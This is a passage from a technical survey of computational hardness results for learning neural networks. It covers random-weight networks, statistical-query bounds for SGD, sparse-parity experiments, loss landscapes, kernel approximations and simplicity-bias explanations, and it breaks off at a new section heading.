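Networks that are hard to learn tend to have very unusual weights. In Li and colleagues' construction, for instance, all the hidden units share one weight vector. Training seems unlikely to produce such an arrangement by accident, so one might hope to learn all networks whose weights are in some sense ordinary.

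A 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues efficiently learns networks with one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs if the weight matrix is *non-degenerate*, which roughly means that no weight vector is close to a linear combination of the others. The network may have biases and output weights of either sign. Adding a little random noise to arbitrary weights almost always makes them non-degenerate. The guarantee does not cover non-Gaussian inputs or deeper networks, which later results address.

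Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, drop the assumption about the inputs. Their networks take an unweighted sum of about log² n ReLUs with random weight vectors and clip it to [0, 1]. An adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights. If random K-SAT is hard to refute, no efficient algorithm can reliably reach an average squared error of 1/10.

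Random weights don't help against such an adversary because, as in Shamir's argument about fixed targets, multiplying the inputs by a suitable matrix can make random weights behave like specially chosen ones. So no property shared by at least 90% of these random networks can guarantee efficient learning on every input distribution. Since the networks' output weights are all 1, requiring positive output weights can't guarantee it either.

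Non-degenerate weights also aren't enough to make learning tractable when the inputs are Gaussian and the network has more layers. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, consider networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output. An adversary chooses the weights, and small Gaussian noise is then added to each one. Learning the resulting networks is still hard if local pseudorandom generators exist.

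The proof modifies the lift from bits to Gaussian inputs so that small changes in the weights don't matter. The network contains units that check conditions, and it outputs 0 if any of them is strongly active. Outside the narrow strips where the network switches, each group of checks either has inputs of at most −1 for every unit or an input of at least 2 for some unit. The noise changes these inputs by at most ½, so inactive units stay inactive and an active one still gets at least 1½, which is enough to force the output to 0. Whoever prepares the training data also adds the noise, so they can compute the correct label from the generator's output bit without knowing its seed.

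A similar argument shows that networks with one hidden layer and an output ReLU are hard to learn when the inputs are random bits with a little Gaussian noise and the weights are noisy too. So slightly perturbing both the weights and the inputs isn't enough to make learning easy, and the input distribution has to be favourable as well.

Networks with fully random weights can be much easier to learn than networks with slightly noisy ones. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any constant error and any constant number of layers, which works on average over the weights. The weights are independent Gaussian variables with the variances commonly used to initialise training. The inputs can follow any distribution on a sphere, as long as the distribution is chosen before the weights are drawn.

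For a fixed input x, the weighted sum w·x is Gaussian when w is random, so the activation can be replaced by a polynomial that approximates it well on average over Gaussian inputs. Doing this at every unit turns the network into a polynomial of constant degree, which regression can learn in polynomial time. Stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network can also learn this polynomial.

The results differ in who chooses what, and in how accurate the predictor has to be:

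| Weights | Inputs | Layers of ReLUs | Error | Efficient algorithm? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-degenerate | Gaussian | 1 | arbitrarily small | yes | Awasthi and colleagues |
| random, with output weights of 1 | chosen after the weights | 1, with clipped output | 1/10 | no, if random K-SAT is hard | Daniely and Vardi |
| chosen, plus slight noise | Gaussian | 3, including the output | 1/n | no, if local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and colleagues |
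| random in every layer | any on a sphere, chosen before the weights | any constant number | any constant | yes | Daniely and colleagues |

The second and fourth rows both require only constant error, but in the second the adversary has seen the weights. It can choose inputs for which w·x does not behave like a typical Gaussian draw, and the guarantee for the polynomial approximation then no longer holds.

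The third and fourth rows differ in the amount of randomness and the accuracy. The algorithm for random networks takes time N^poly(1/ε), where N is the size of the network, so it isn't efficient at error 1/n. The bound is impractical even for constant errors. With one hidden layer of ReLUs and an error of 0.1, the exponent is around four million, up to a constant factor. For some smooth activations, the exponent is only a power of log(1/ε). Daniely and colleagues cite proofs that statistical-query algorithms fail on random networks once the number of layers grows faster than log n.

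### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

Real inputs are neither Gaussian nor chosen by an adversary. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that whether this makes networks learnable depends on the size of the surface as well as its dimension.

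Learning is easy if a polynomial number of random examples covers the surface densely. When a network has polynomially bounded size and weights and a constant number of layers, its output changes by at most a polynomial amount per unit of distance. The learner can therefore store the examples and give each new input the label of the nearest one. If the output changes by at most 1,000 per unit of distance and the prediction has to be within 0.1, the nearest example must be within 0.0001. A curve of length 10 divides into 100,000 pieces of that length, and a little over a million random examples will probably hit all of them. But a five-dimensional surface of volume 1 divides into about 10²⁰ pieces of that width. The method is efficient only if the dimension is a small constant and the volume doesn't grow too fast with n.

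If the volume of the set containing the inputs is not limited, learning can be hard even when that set is a curve. Kiani and colleagues construct a curve inside the n-dimensional cube that passes through exponentially many of its corner regions. Inputs on this curve behave much like random bits, so the hardness proofs for bits also apply to learning one-hidden-layer networks on the curve. These proofs show unconditionally that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the networks and, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm of any kind can.

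Learning can be hard even when the curve has no sharp bends. Kiani and colleagues measure smoothness by the *reach*, the largest distance D such that every point closer than D to the surface has a unique nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and a surface that nearly touches itself has a very small reach. Learning can be hard for any reach that grows more slowly than √n, the length of the cube's longest diagonal. If the reach grows faster than √n, random examples cover the surface efficiently and learning is easy. Kiani and colleagues leave open the case where the reach grows in proportion to √n.

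They think real data probably lie between the two cases. In their experiments on images, they examine how the dimension varies across a dataset, whereas their theorems assume one fixed dimension. They also cite evidence that real surfaces may be too large for nearest-neighbour learning to be efficient. Low dimension could still partly explain why training works, but the hypothesis alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

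### Learners that can query the network

A learner that can choose inputs and see the network's exact outputs can efficiently learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an algorithm that allows any signs, any biases and any arrangement of the weight vectors. Its query count and running time are polynomial in n, k, 1/ε and the size of the weights. The error is still measured on average over Gaussian inputs.

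The algorithm evaluates the network along a random line through the input space. The output along this line is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. Comparing the network's gradients on either side of such a point reveals that unit's weights.

For example, let

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) − max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and move from (0, 0.1) to (0, 1). The second unit is inactive all the way. The gradient is (0, 0) until x₂ = ½ and (3, 4) afterwards, which gives the first unit's weights. Its bias follows from the position of the kink, since 3 × 0 + 4 × ½ = 2.

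Earlier methods found kinks by binary search, which can fail when several lie close together. Chen, Klivans and Meka give the example

max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ).

This function is 0 everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + δ. The slope is 0 at both ends of the line and in the middle, so a binary search can't determine which half contains the bump. Finding it takes about 1/δ queries, which can be arbitrarily many.

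But a predictor can be accurate without reproducing every kink. If the output weights are bounded, a very narrow bump hardly affects the average error. Chen, Klivans and Meka prove more generally that a much smaller network can approximate any cluster of nearly identical units. Their algorithm divides the line into short equal intervals, compares the gradients in different intervals to collect candidate units, and finds the output weights by linear regression.

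Queries also make Li and colleagues' lattice-based networks easy to learn, because the gradient of the zigzag is γw or −γw at almost every relevant point, where w is the secret direction. A learner can find this gradient with n + 1 exact queries, one at a starting point and one after a small step from it along each coordinate. Random examples are too far apart for this, because the output passes through many periods between one example and the next.

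Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that adding the right kind of noise to a deployed model's answers might make it provably hard to copy the model in this way. Under cryptographic assumptions, this is already provably hard for sufficiently deep networks.

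## Do statistical-query bounds hold for stochastic gradient descent as it is run?

The statistical-query (SQ) bound for parities covers gradient descent when each step uses the gradient averaged over the whole input distribution, known only up to some error. But people usually run *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD), which averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, sometimes just one. That gradient depends on individual examples, and an algorithm that sees individual examples can find a parity by Gaussian elimination.

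*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives a predictor whose weights can store an exact copy of a training example after a single gradient step. The predictor is p(x) = 1 − w·x, where the inputs are bits and all weights start at 0. If the first example has label 0, the gradient of the loss ½(p(x) − y)² is −x, so a step with learning rate 1 sets w equal to x. If the step instead averaged the gradient over a million examples, each example would contribute at most a millionth to each weight, and rounding could erase that contribution, so the batch size and the precision both matter.

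### Large batches with noise

Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, prove a bound that includes the batch size. It uses the *cross-predictability* of a family of targets with labels +1 and −1. To compute it, draw two targets F and F′ independently from the family, average F(x)·F′(x) over the inputs, square the result, and average over all such draws:

C = E_{F,F′}[(E_x[F(x)·F′(x)])²].

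If the family has only one member, C = 1. Different parities of n uniform bits are uncorrelated, so C = 2⁻ⁿ for the family of all parities. For parities of k hidden bits, C is 1 divided by the number of subsets of size k. Because C is an average over the family, a small value implies that learning fails on typical targets, not just on the worst one.

In the theorem, each step averages the gradient over m fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The trained network then errs on a new input with probability at least

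1/2 − (J/σ)·(1/m + C)^(1/4).

The *junk flow* J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on coin-flip labels. The proof compares that run with the real one. If C is small and m is large, the true labels change each gradient so little that the noise hides the difference. The final network is then almost indistinguishable from one trained on coin-flip labels, which predicts no better than chance. The 1/m term appears because even unrelated functions correlate slightly by chance on any m examples.

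For a network with a million weights, derivatives of at most 1 and 100,000 training steps, J is at most 10⁸. With noise level σ = 10⁻⁶ and parities of 400 bits, noisy gradient descent on the whole distribution beats guessing by less than 10⁻¹⁶. For finite batches, however, these numbers give a useful bound only if the batch size m is above 10⁵⁷. The estimate of J is crude, and Abbe and Sandon have a sharper version for parities, but the theorem gives no useful bound for batches of a few hundred examples.

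### A network that runs another algorithm

No theorem of this kind can cover small batches for every network and every choice of initial weights. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns a family from examples, Abbe and Sandon can construct, without knowing the target, a polynomial-size network on which SGD with one example per step almost matches that algorithm's accuracy. This holds even when each step adds a small error to every weight, although errors of that size stop SQ algorithms from learning parities.

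Any such algorithm repeatedly reads an example and computes the new contents of its memory from the example and the old contents. In the construction, part of the network copies a circuit that does this calculation. SGD would normally change the weights in that part and ruin the calculation. To prevent this, Abbe and Sandon use an activation function that is constant on some intervals, and they ensure that the units in the copied circuit only receive inputs from those intervals. The derivatives with respect to the circuit's weights are then all 0, so SGD does not change them.

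Other weights serve as the memory. Each affects the output only along paths that the circuit can block by pushing a unit on the path into an interval where its activation is constant. If the circuit blocks every path from a memory weight, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is 0, so the weight keeps its value. If the circuit leaves a path open, the gradient step changes the weight by a known amount, which flips the stored bit.

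An example produces no gradient if the network already predicts its label correctly, so the network can't store anything from it. Abbe and Sandon add random bits to the inputs so that this doesn't bias the sample the algorithm receives. Learning parities doesn't require the extra bits, because Gaussian elimination works even if all the examples have the same label.

SGD can learn parities of n bits in polynomial time by emulating Gaussian elimination, using a network of size n² with about log n layers. The network has to be large enough to store the equations. Abbe and Sandon use a memory bound by Ran Raz to conclude that networks with far fewer than n²/log n weights, each of limited precision, can't learn parities from polynomially many examples, even though networks of that size can represent them.

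Nobody trains networks this way, because whoever builds the network must already have a learning algorithm and could run it directly. Here, SGD only writes to the memory. Abbe and colleagues say that such a network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". The construction also does not weaken the cryptographic results, since it can only imitate efficient learners that exist.

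### Batch size against precision

Abbe and colleagues worked out how the power of SGD depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ. In their model, each step computes the derivatives on b fresh examples, limits each derivative to the range from −1 to 1, averages over the examples, and rounds the averages to multiples of ρ.

If bρ < 1/8, SGD is as powerful as PAC learning, in the sense that for any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, there is a network on which SGD does about as well. If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and δ a small allowed loss in accuracy, SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm with tolerance ρ/8. Nobody knows how powerful SGD is between these limits.

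The first limit comes from counting. In a batch of b examples, a single example changes the average of a yes/no quantity by 1/b. If the error in the average is less than 1/(2b), a learner can count exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property, and use such counts to isolate one example. In a batch of 1,000 examples with uniform bits, about one begins with any given ten bits. When exactly one does, the learner can work out the rest of that example from the counts for the remaining bits. Since each step uses a new batch, the learner builds up the ten bits one at a time, choosing each at random in proportion to the counts, so that the example it extracts comes from the right distribution.

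This requires many averages over the same batch, which a gradient provides because it has one component per weight. Yang's version of the SQ model draws a fresh sample for each query, and parities stay hard in that model even when the learner receives exact sample averages.

The second limit comes from sampling error in the gradient, which is about 1/√b for batch size b. If this error is much smaller than the rounding precision ρ, rounding hides it, and the learner gets no more information from the gradient than from an SQ answer.

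The table gives both limits for three precisions. L is an unspecified constant times the logarithm above. With a million weights, 100,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 30.

| Precision ρ | As strong as PAC learning | No stronger than SQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) | b below 32 | b above 65,536·L |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) | b below 128 | b above 1 million·L |
| 2⁻²³ (about 10⁻⁷) | b below 1 million | b above 7 × 10¹³·L |

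The last row roughly corresponds to 32-bit arithmetic, although floating-point numbers round relative to their size rather than to a fixed grid. At that precision, batches of hundreds or thousands of examples are well within the range where SGD can in principle imitate any learner. At the lowest precision in the table, batches of this size mostly fall between the two limits. The SQ bound therefore does not cover SGD with ordinary batches.

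The same holds when every step uses the whole training set. On m fixed examples, gradient descent can imitate any learner if ρ < 1/(8m). The proof that it is no stronger than SQ learning requires m to be larger than about Tp/ρ², where T is the number of steps and p the number of weights, because every step reuses the same examples and later steps can depend on information about them from earlier ones. With a million weights, 100,000 steps and ρ = 0.001, the proof requires more than about 10¹⁷ examples.

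### Random initial weights and symmetry

The imitating networks start from carefully chosen weights, whereas ordinary training draws them at random from a distribution that stays the same when the input coordinates are reordered. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* uses this symmetry to extend the bounds from random targets to fixed ones. With such initial weights, a fully connected network is as likely to learn the parity of bits 1 to 10 as the parity of any other ten bits, so if training fails on a random subset of ten, it also fails on bits 1 to 10.

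Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the Non-Universality of Deep Learning*, develop this into general limits on noisy gradient descent. They characterise the functions of uniformly random bits that fully connected networks can weakly learn, and find that networks with one hidden layer can weakly learn every function that deeper ones can. Networks trained this way cannot weakly learn a parity of k of the n input bits if both k and n − k grow with n, because the number of subsets of size k then grows faster than any polynomial in n.

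Cryptographic assumptions also imply hardness for SGD. If SGD could learn one fixed target from a random initialization with a symmetric distribution, it could learn every version of that target that the symmetry produces. For some targets, the assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can do this. This argument doesn't rule out SGD learning parities with exact labels, because Gaussian elimination learns all of them efficiently. With noisy labels, SGD fails at every batch size if learning parity with noise is hard, because SGD is an efficient algorithm.

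### Training on sparse parities

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether ordinary SGD does better than an SQ algorithm on exact parities. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied *sparse* parities, where the label depends on only k of the n uniformly random bits. The computation SQ algorithms need for this problem grows as n^Ω(k). With 30 bits and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible subsets, few enough that training might succeed.

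The experiments covered 15 configurations. Some were networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units and ReLU or polynomial activations. Others used zigzag or sine activations, which let a single unit compute a parity, or multiplied k weighted sums together. The task was to learn parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits from inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, using batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples and three kinds of random initial weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs in at least 5 of 25 runs. Successful runs took at most 100,000 steps, and the number of steps was at most c·n^(αk), where c and α were small constants that depended on the architecture. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also learned these parities, but only with batches of at least 16 and the Adam optimiser, a variant of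 SGD.

In most configurations, the error stayed close to that of guessing for a long time, then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give evidence against the explanation that SGD wanders at random until it finds the right subset. A random search is more likely to finish on its first attempt than on any other, yet in a million runs none succeeded near the start. Runs with the same initial weights but different examples took similar times. The number of steps also depended on k, although nothing in the initial weights favours functions of few bits.

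The gradient contains information about the subset from the beginning. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and take a single ReLU whose weights are all 1. If the loss is −y·p(x), the derivative with respect to weight i is

−E[y·xᵢ·(1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0, else 0)].

y·xᵢ is a parity of k − 1 bits when i is in the hidden subset, because xᵢ cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. The function in brackets indicates whether most of the bits are positive, and it correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits. For n = 31 and k = 4, the derivative has size 0.0025 for hidden bits and 0.0003 for the rest. Averaging over a few million examples is enough to tell the two groups apart. In general, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1).

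Barak and colleagues use this to prove that SGD on a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns sparse parities of an even number of bits, but the proof requires a particular choice of initial weights and batches of more than nᵏ examples. Their only proof for batches of any size is for a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate block of inputs containing one hidden bit.

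The simplified network also explains the plateau. With very large batches, only the k weights on the hidden bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3, if all weights start at 1, the weights on the hidden bits equal 1/(1 − t) at time t. With 100 inputs per block, the other 99 weights in each block stay at 1 and act as noise. At t = 0.5, the hidden bits' weights have doubled, but the correlation between output and label is only 0.008. It reaches 0.36 at t = 0.9 and 0.985 at t = 0.99. The hidden bits' weights grow steadily, but the error barely falls until near the end. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight since the start showed similar progress during the plateau.

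With one example per step, SGD could in principle run Gaussian elimination, but the number of steps ordinary networks needed still grew with k roughly as the SQ bound predicts. The evidence comes from small problems, and training fell further behind at larger n, where the number of steps increased with a higher power of n.

### Gradient training against program search

Singhal and colleagues compared larger networks with their program search, which had recovered ten-bit parities from 200 examples. For the search, they put 100 of the examples in a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5, asked up to five times for a short Python function, and kept the function with the fewest errors on the other 100. For the comparison, they trained a transformer with about 1.4 billion weights from random values on 200 examples.

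With 100 input bits, the search also recovered three-bit parities exactly. The transformer fitted its training data perfectly but labeled only 49.7% of test inputs correctly for three-bit parities and 50.3% for ten-bit ones. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the same number of examples also stayed near chance on parities, as did larger models prompted with the examples and a new input to label.

The failure on ten-bit parities fits the SQ bound, since 100 bits have 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of size ten. The bound does not explain the failure on three-bit parities. The transformer was also near chance with 20 input bits, which have only 1,140 subsets of size three, and Barak and colleagues' much smaller networks learned parities of this size. Those networks, however, saw fresh examples at every step, for up to 100,000 steps, while the transformer reused 200 examples for about 2,000 steps. Barak and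 colleagues found that networks trained on a small fixed set can memorise it first and generalise only much later, so the transformer may have needed more training steps as well as more data.

Training on ten-bit parities also failed when Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 examples, a smaller transformer and about 390,000 steps. Their theorem doesn't cover these runs, which updated all the weights at once with a variant of Adam. It bounds the number of steps for SGD that updates one weight at a time and so obtains only one average from each batch.

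GPT-5 also had more prior knowledge than the method it was compared with. It had been trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, and could recognise a parity as a likely rule. Its success therefore doesn't show what a learner without this background could do with 200 examples.

For parities, the SQ bound describes ordinary training well, even at batch sizes where no theorem guarantees it. But it can only be used to predict failure. Abbe and colleagues prove that SGD can solve every problem an SQ algorithm can, at any batch size and given fine enough precision, but again only on a network built for the purpose. A standard network may still fail on a problem that is easy for SQ algorithms.

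## Which explanations of successful training do the hardness results rule out?

Stochastic gradient descent fails on hidden parities roughly as the statistical-query bound predicts, but it succeeds on many practical tasks with networks that can also express parities. An explanation of why training works that relies only on the network and the training method would also apply to parities, so either it is wrong or it proves less than successful learning. An adequate explanation must also rely on some property that practical targets have and hard targets lack.

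Furman and colleagues turn this test into two requirements for simplified models of deep learning. The model must contain targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps, and it must be able to compute those targets in polynomial time. Without the second requirement, slow learning would be unsurprising, because even a single prediction could take too long.

The hardness results don't rule out the explanation that training succeeds because the weights are small. Livni and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, where the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most L. If L grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, these networks can express the intersections of halfspaces that are hard to learn under standard assumptions. If L is a constant, a polynomial-time algorithm learns them. The guarantee is weak, since for L = 3 the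 bound on the running time is a polynomial in n^55, but keeping L constant does exclude the hard targets, which several better-known explanations fail to do.

### No bad local minima

Gradient descent moves downhill on the loss, so it could get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere. Researchers have proved that this cannot happen for some simple models. The best-known example is the deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices and has no activation function. But it can compute only linear functions, so it cannot represent any of the targets that are hard to learn.

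Furman and colleagues study a richer model, the *tree tensor network*. Each node of a tree receives vectors from the nodes below it and passes one vector up. Its output is linear in each input separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a node with two inputs can compute any logic gate. A tree of n − 1 exclusive-or nodes can therefore compute the parity of n bits, and other weights give the parities of subsets. The statistical-query bound then implies that gradient descent cannot learn this class in polynomially many steps.

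Nevertheless, Furman and colleagues prove that every *minimum-norm* local minimum of the model has zero loss, provided that some setting of the weights computes the target exactly and the loss is the squared error averaged over all inputs. A setting is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps starts at a minimum-norm setting, it only reaches other minimum-norm settings. From a setting that is not minimum-norm and has nonzero loss, there is still a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

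A loss landscape can have no bad local minima even when the target is hard to learn. The difficulty may come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. In the parity tree, one saddle point occurs where every weight is ½ and the network gives both answers a score of ½ on every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). The exponent is large because changing the weights leaves the network's output uncorrelated with the parity unless the change alters all n/2 bottom nodes and the top node together.

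A particular path shows how flat this is. The weights of an exclusive-or node are the sum of a constant part and a part that carries the parity. Multiply the second part by s in every node, so that s = 0 is the saddle and s = 1 is the solution. The correct answer then gets a score of

½(1 + s^(n−1)).

For 64 bits and s = 0.9, the score is 0.5007, and the loss has fallen by only about 0.3%. Near the saddle, the speed of gradient descent along this path is proportional to s^(n−2), so halving the starting value of s makes escaping it take about 2⁶¹ times as long. A similar product of small factors caused the plateau in Barak and colleagues' simplified network for sparse parities.

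The saddle result describes the loss near one point, so it doesn't prove that training comes close to that point or stays there. Furman and colleagues leave open how long noisy gradient descent would need to escape it. Their proof about the parity saddle has not been checked by computer, unlike their proofs that bad minimum-norm minima don't exist and that every non-optimal critical point uses only part of some node's capacity.

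The theorem also does not describe ordinary networks, some of which have bad local minima. Furman and colleagues give counterexamples when the weights are not minimum-norm, the target is not exactly expressible, the loss is not the squared error, or the network is not a tree. But one model is enough to show that a landscape without bad local minima does not guarantee efficient learning. Their absence still helps, because noisy gradient descent takes time exponential in the height of the surrounding barrier to escape a bad local minimum.

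### Extra width

Larger networks are often easier to train. Livni and colleagues generated examples with 150 inputs, labelled them with a random network of 60 hidden ReLUs, and trained networks with one, two, four and eight times as many hidden units. SGD converged much faster on the wider networks.

A wide enough network can usually fit any labels, which is part of why training succeeds. This can't explain why a network predicts well on new inputs, because it holds even for random labels. The transformer that Singhal and colleagues trained on parities had more than a billion weights, but it only memorised its 200 examples.

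Making the trained network wider helps with one kind of hardness. Finding the weights of a three-unit network is NP-complete because the learner must return a network of that size. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) proves more results of this kind and suggests that learners may need networks much larger than the target for training to be tractable.

The hardness results for improper learning also apply to learners that train a wider network than the target, because the wider network is still an efficiently computable predictor. If targets with k hidden units are hard to learn, an efficient learner can't succeed by training k¹⁰ units instead. The theorems don't rule out success with exponential width, but a network that wide would be too large to run.

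We can estimate how width affects gradient descent on n-bit parities from the variance bound G²/2ⁿ, where G measures the size of the network's derivatives. A million times as many weights, with derivatives of the same size, would multiply G² by a million. For 100-bit parities, the bound would still be only about 10⁻²⁴ times the original G².

Livni and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this because its targets had random weights. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm can typically learn networks with one hidden layer and random weights from Gaussian inputs.

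### Kernel approximations of wide networks

A more detailed theory of wide networks replaces the network with a linear model. If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights. These derivatives act as fixed features of the input, and training only has to find their coefficients, which is a convex problem for the squared loss. The *neural tangent kernel* measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their features. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) extends the comparison to finite ReLU networks that are wide enough, whose predictions after full training match those of regression with the kernel.

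The kernel theory can explain why the training loss goes to zero. But if the kernel is positive definite on the training inputs, the loss goes to zero for any labels, so this doesn't explain learning any more than extra width does. Whether the predictor works on new inputs depends on how well the features suit the target.

For most parities, no fixed features do. Any predictor built from p features lies in a space of at most p dimensions. The 2ⁿ parities are an orthonormal basis for all functions of n bits, so the squared lengths of their projections onto this space add up to at most p. For labels of +1 and −1, the average squared error over all parities is therefore at least

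1 − p/2ⁿ,

while always answering 0 has an error of 1. With 100 bits and a trillion features, the average improvement is less than 10⁻¹⁸. The same bound covers regression with any kernel, because its predictor is a weighted sum of one function per training example.

*Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) proves similar bounds for any class with a large SQ dimension, even if the features are random. These bounds are for the squared loss, and proving an equally strong bound on the fraction of wrong labels would settle a long-standing question about circuits.

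The kernel theory leaves out too much, though it does not wrongly predict that wide networks learn parities. Furman and colleagues point out that evaluating a kernel predictor takes about as many resources as learning it, so a kernel model cannot contain functions that are quick to compute but slow to learn. It also misses functions that networks can learn. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that for any fixed distribution of features, there are single ReLUs that no feasible combination of those features can approximate.

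*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the gap between gradient descent and kernel methods is nearly as large as possible. The target is the parity of k hidden bits, written as +1 and −1. Most inputs are uniformly random, but in a small fraction each bit is +1 with probability ¾. Among these biased inputs, the average product of the label and a bit is four times as large for a hidden bit as for any other. A gradient step can therefore find the hidden bits, and the model in the example then switches to computing their parity and makes no errors. A kernel method can do little on the uniform inputs, so it can improve on always answering 0 by at most roughly the fraction of inputs that are biased.

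The model was designed for this purpose, so the example doesn't show that standard networks do the same. But Malach and colleagues also prove that if a model outputs 0 on every input before training and gradient descent then succeeds, the tangent kernel must have at least a small advantage, polynomial in the parameters of training. In that setting, the kernel can explain the first signal that training picks up without explaining the final accuracy.

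### A preference for short programs

Another explanation is that training favours simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that networks with randomly chosen weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Here a function is simple if its outputs have a short description.

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* makes the stronger claim that deep learning succeeds because it searches for short programs built from reusable parts. One piece of evidence is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and later began to get the others right. By then, its weights represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them with trigonometric identities.

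A short program can be learned from few examples. Singhal and colleagues consider a learner that tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits the data. If the target is a program of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, about 5,700 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, but the learner may have to try up to 10²⁰ programs of that length.

A preference for short programs can explain why a short program predicts well once the learner has found it, but not how the learner finds it. A pseudorandom function has a short program, made up of a cipher's code and a 128-bit key, but no efficient learner can find that program or anything that predicts as well. Requiring the program to be fast as well as short doesn't help, because the cipher is fast. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about pseudorandom strings. If a generator stretches 128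 bits into a million, a short, fast program produces the resulting string, but to any polynomial-time observer the string contains almost a million bits of randomness.

Parities have even shorter descriptions, since choosing ten positions out of 100 takes 44 bits. Yet Singhal and colleagues' transformers did not find the rule even from 100,000 examples. So training by gradient descent doesn't simply favor the shortest program that fits the data.

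The claim about random weights is compatible with this, because it limits how often complicated functions appear but allows some simple functions to almost never appear. The essay on program synthesis presents its claim as a hypothesis and says that nobody yet understands how gradient descent could carry out such a search efficiently. To pass the test, the hypothesis would have to specify which short programs training can find.

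### Does hardness matter for real networks?

One objection to the test is that the theorems are asymptotic. They describe what happens as n grows, whereas a real network has a fixed size. Strictly, the statement that no polynomial-time algorithm exists implies nothing about n = 100.

This objection succeeds against some of the theorems. Daniely and Vardi's result for a fixed number of ReLUs gives no useful lower bound for 21 ReLUs, and proofs that rely on padding show little about networks of practical size.

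Other results give explicit bounds for a fixed problem size. The statistical-query bound shows that statistical-query algorithms cannot feasibly learn parities of 100 bits, although a network with 100 hidden ReLUs can express them. The kernel bound is just as explicit. The pseudorandom-function argument also works at a fixed size, because it turns a training run that beats guessing into an attack on the underlying cipher that takes about as much computation.

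That argument requires a network that can compute the cipher. Large networks have more than enough weights, but they may have too few layers, because ciphers and hash functions apply many steps in sequence. Singhal and colleagues' transformer stayed near chance on a target based on the hash function SHA-256, possibly because it could not express the target. Parities are better evidence about real networks, since one hidden layer can compute them.

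Another objection is that hard targets are rare. The theorems show only that each learner fails on some targets in a class, and Furman and colleagues accept that gradient descent may learn most targets efficiently.

How rare hard targets are depends on how the targets are drawn. No learner can predict a random function of 100 bits, but such a function is also too complex for any feasible network to compute. If the target is a network with a constant number of layers and random weights, Daniely and colleagues' algorithm typically learns it to any constant error in polynomial time, though with an enormous exponent. If the target is a pseudorandom function with a random key, every efficient learner fails for nearly all keys.

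Practical targets don't come from any of these distributions, so hard targets could still be rare in practice. But that would mean practical targets share some property that makes them easy to learn, and the rarity objection doesn't explain successful training until someone identifies that property.

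## What could separate the targets met in practice from the hard ones?

The difference probably lies in the data, because the same network can succeed or fail depending on the labels. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a standard vision network on photographs with their real labels, and it predicted well on new photographs. When trained on random labels instead, the network fitted almost all of them but learned nothing that helped with new photographs. A property that explains success must exclude not only random labels, which follow no rule, but also parities and pseudorandom functions, which follow short rules that training doesn't find.

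### Functions built from small parts

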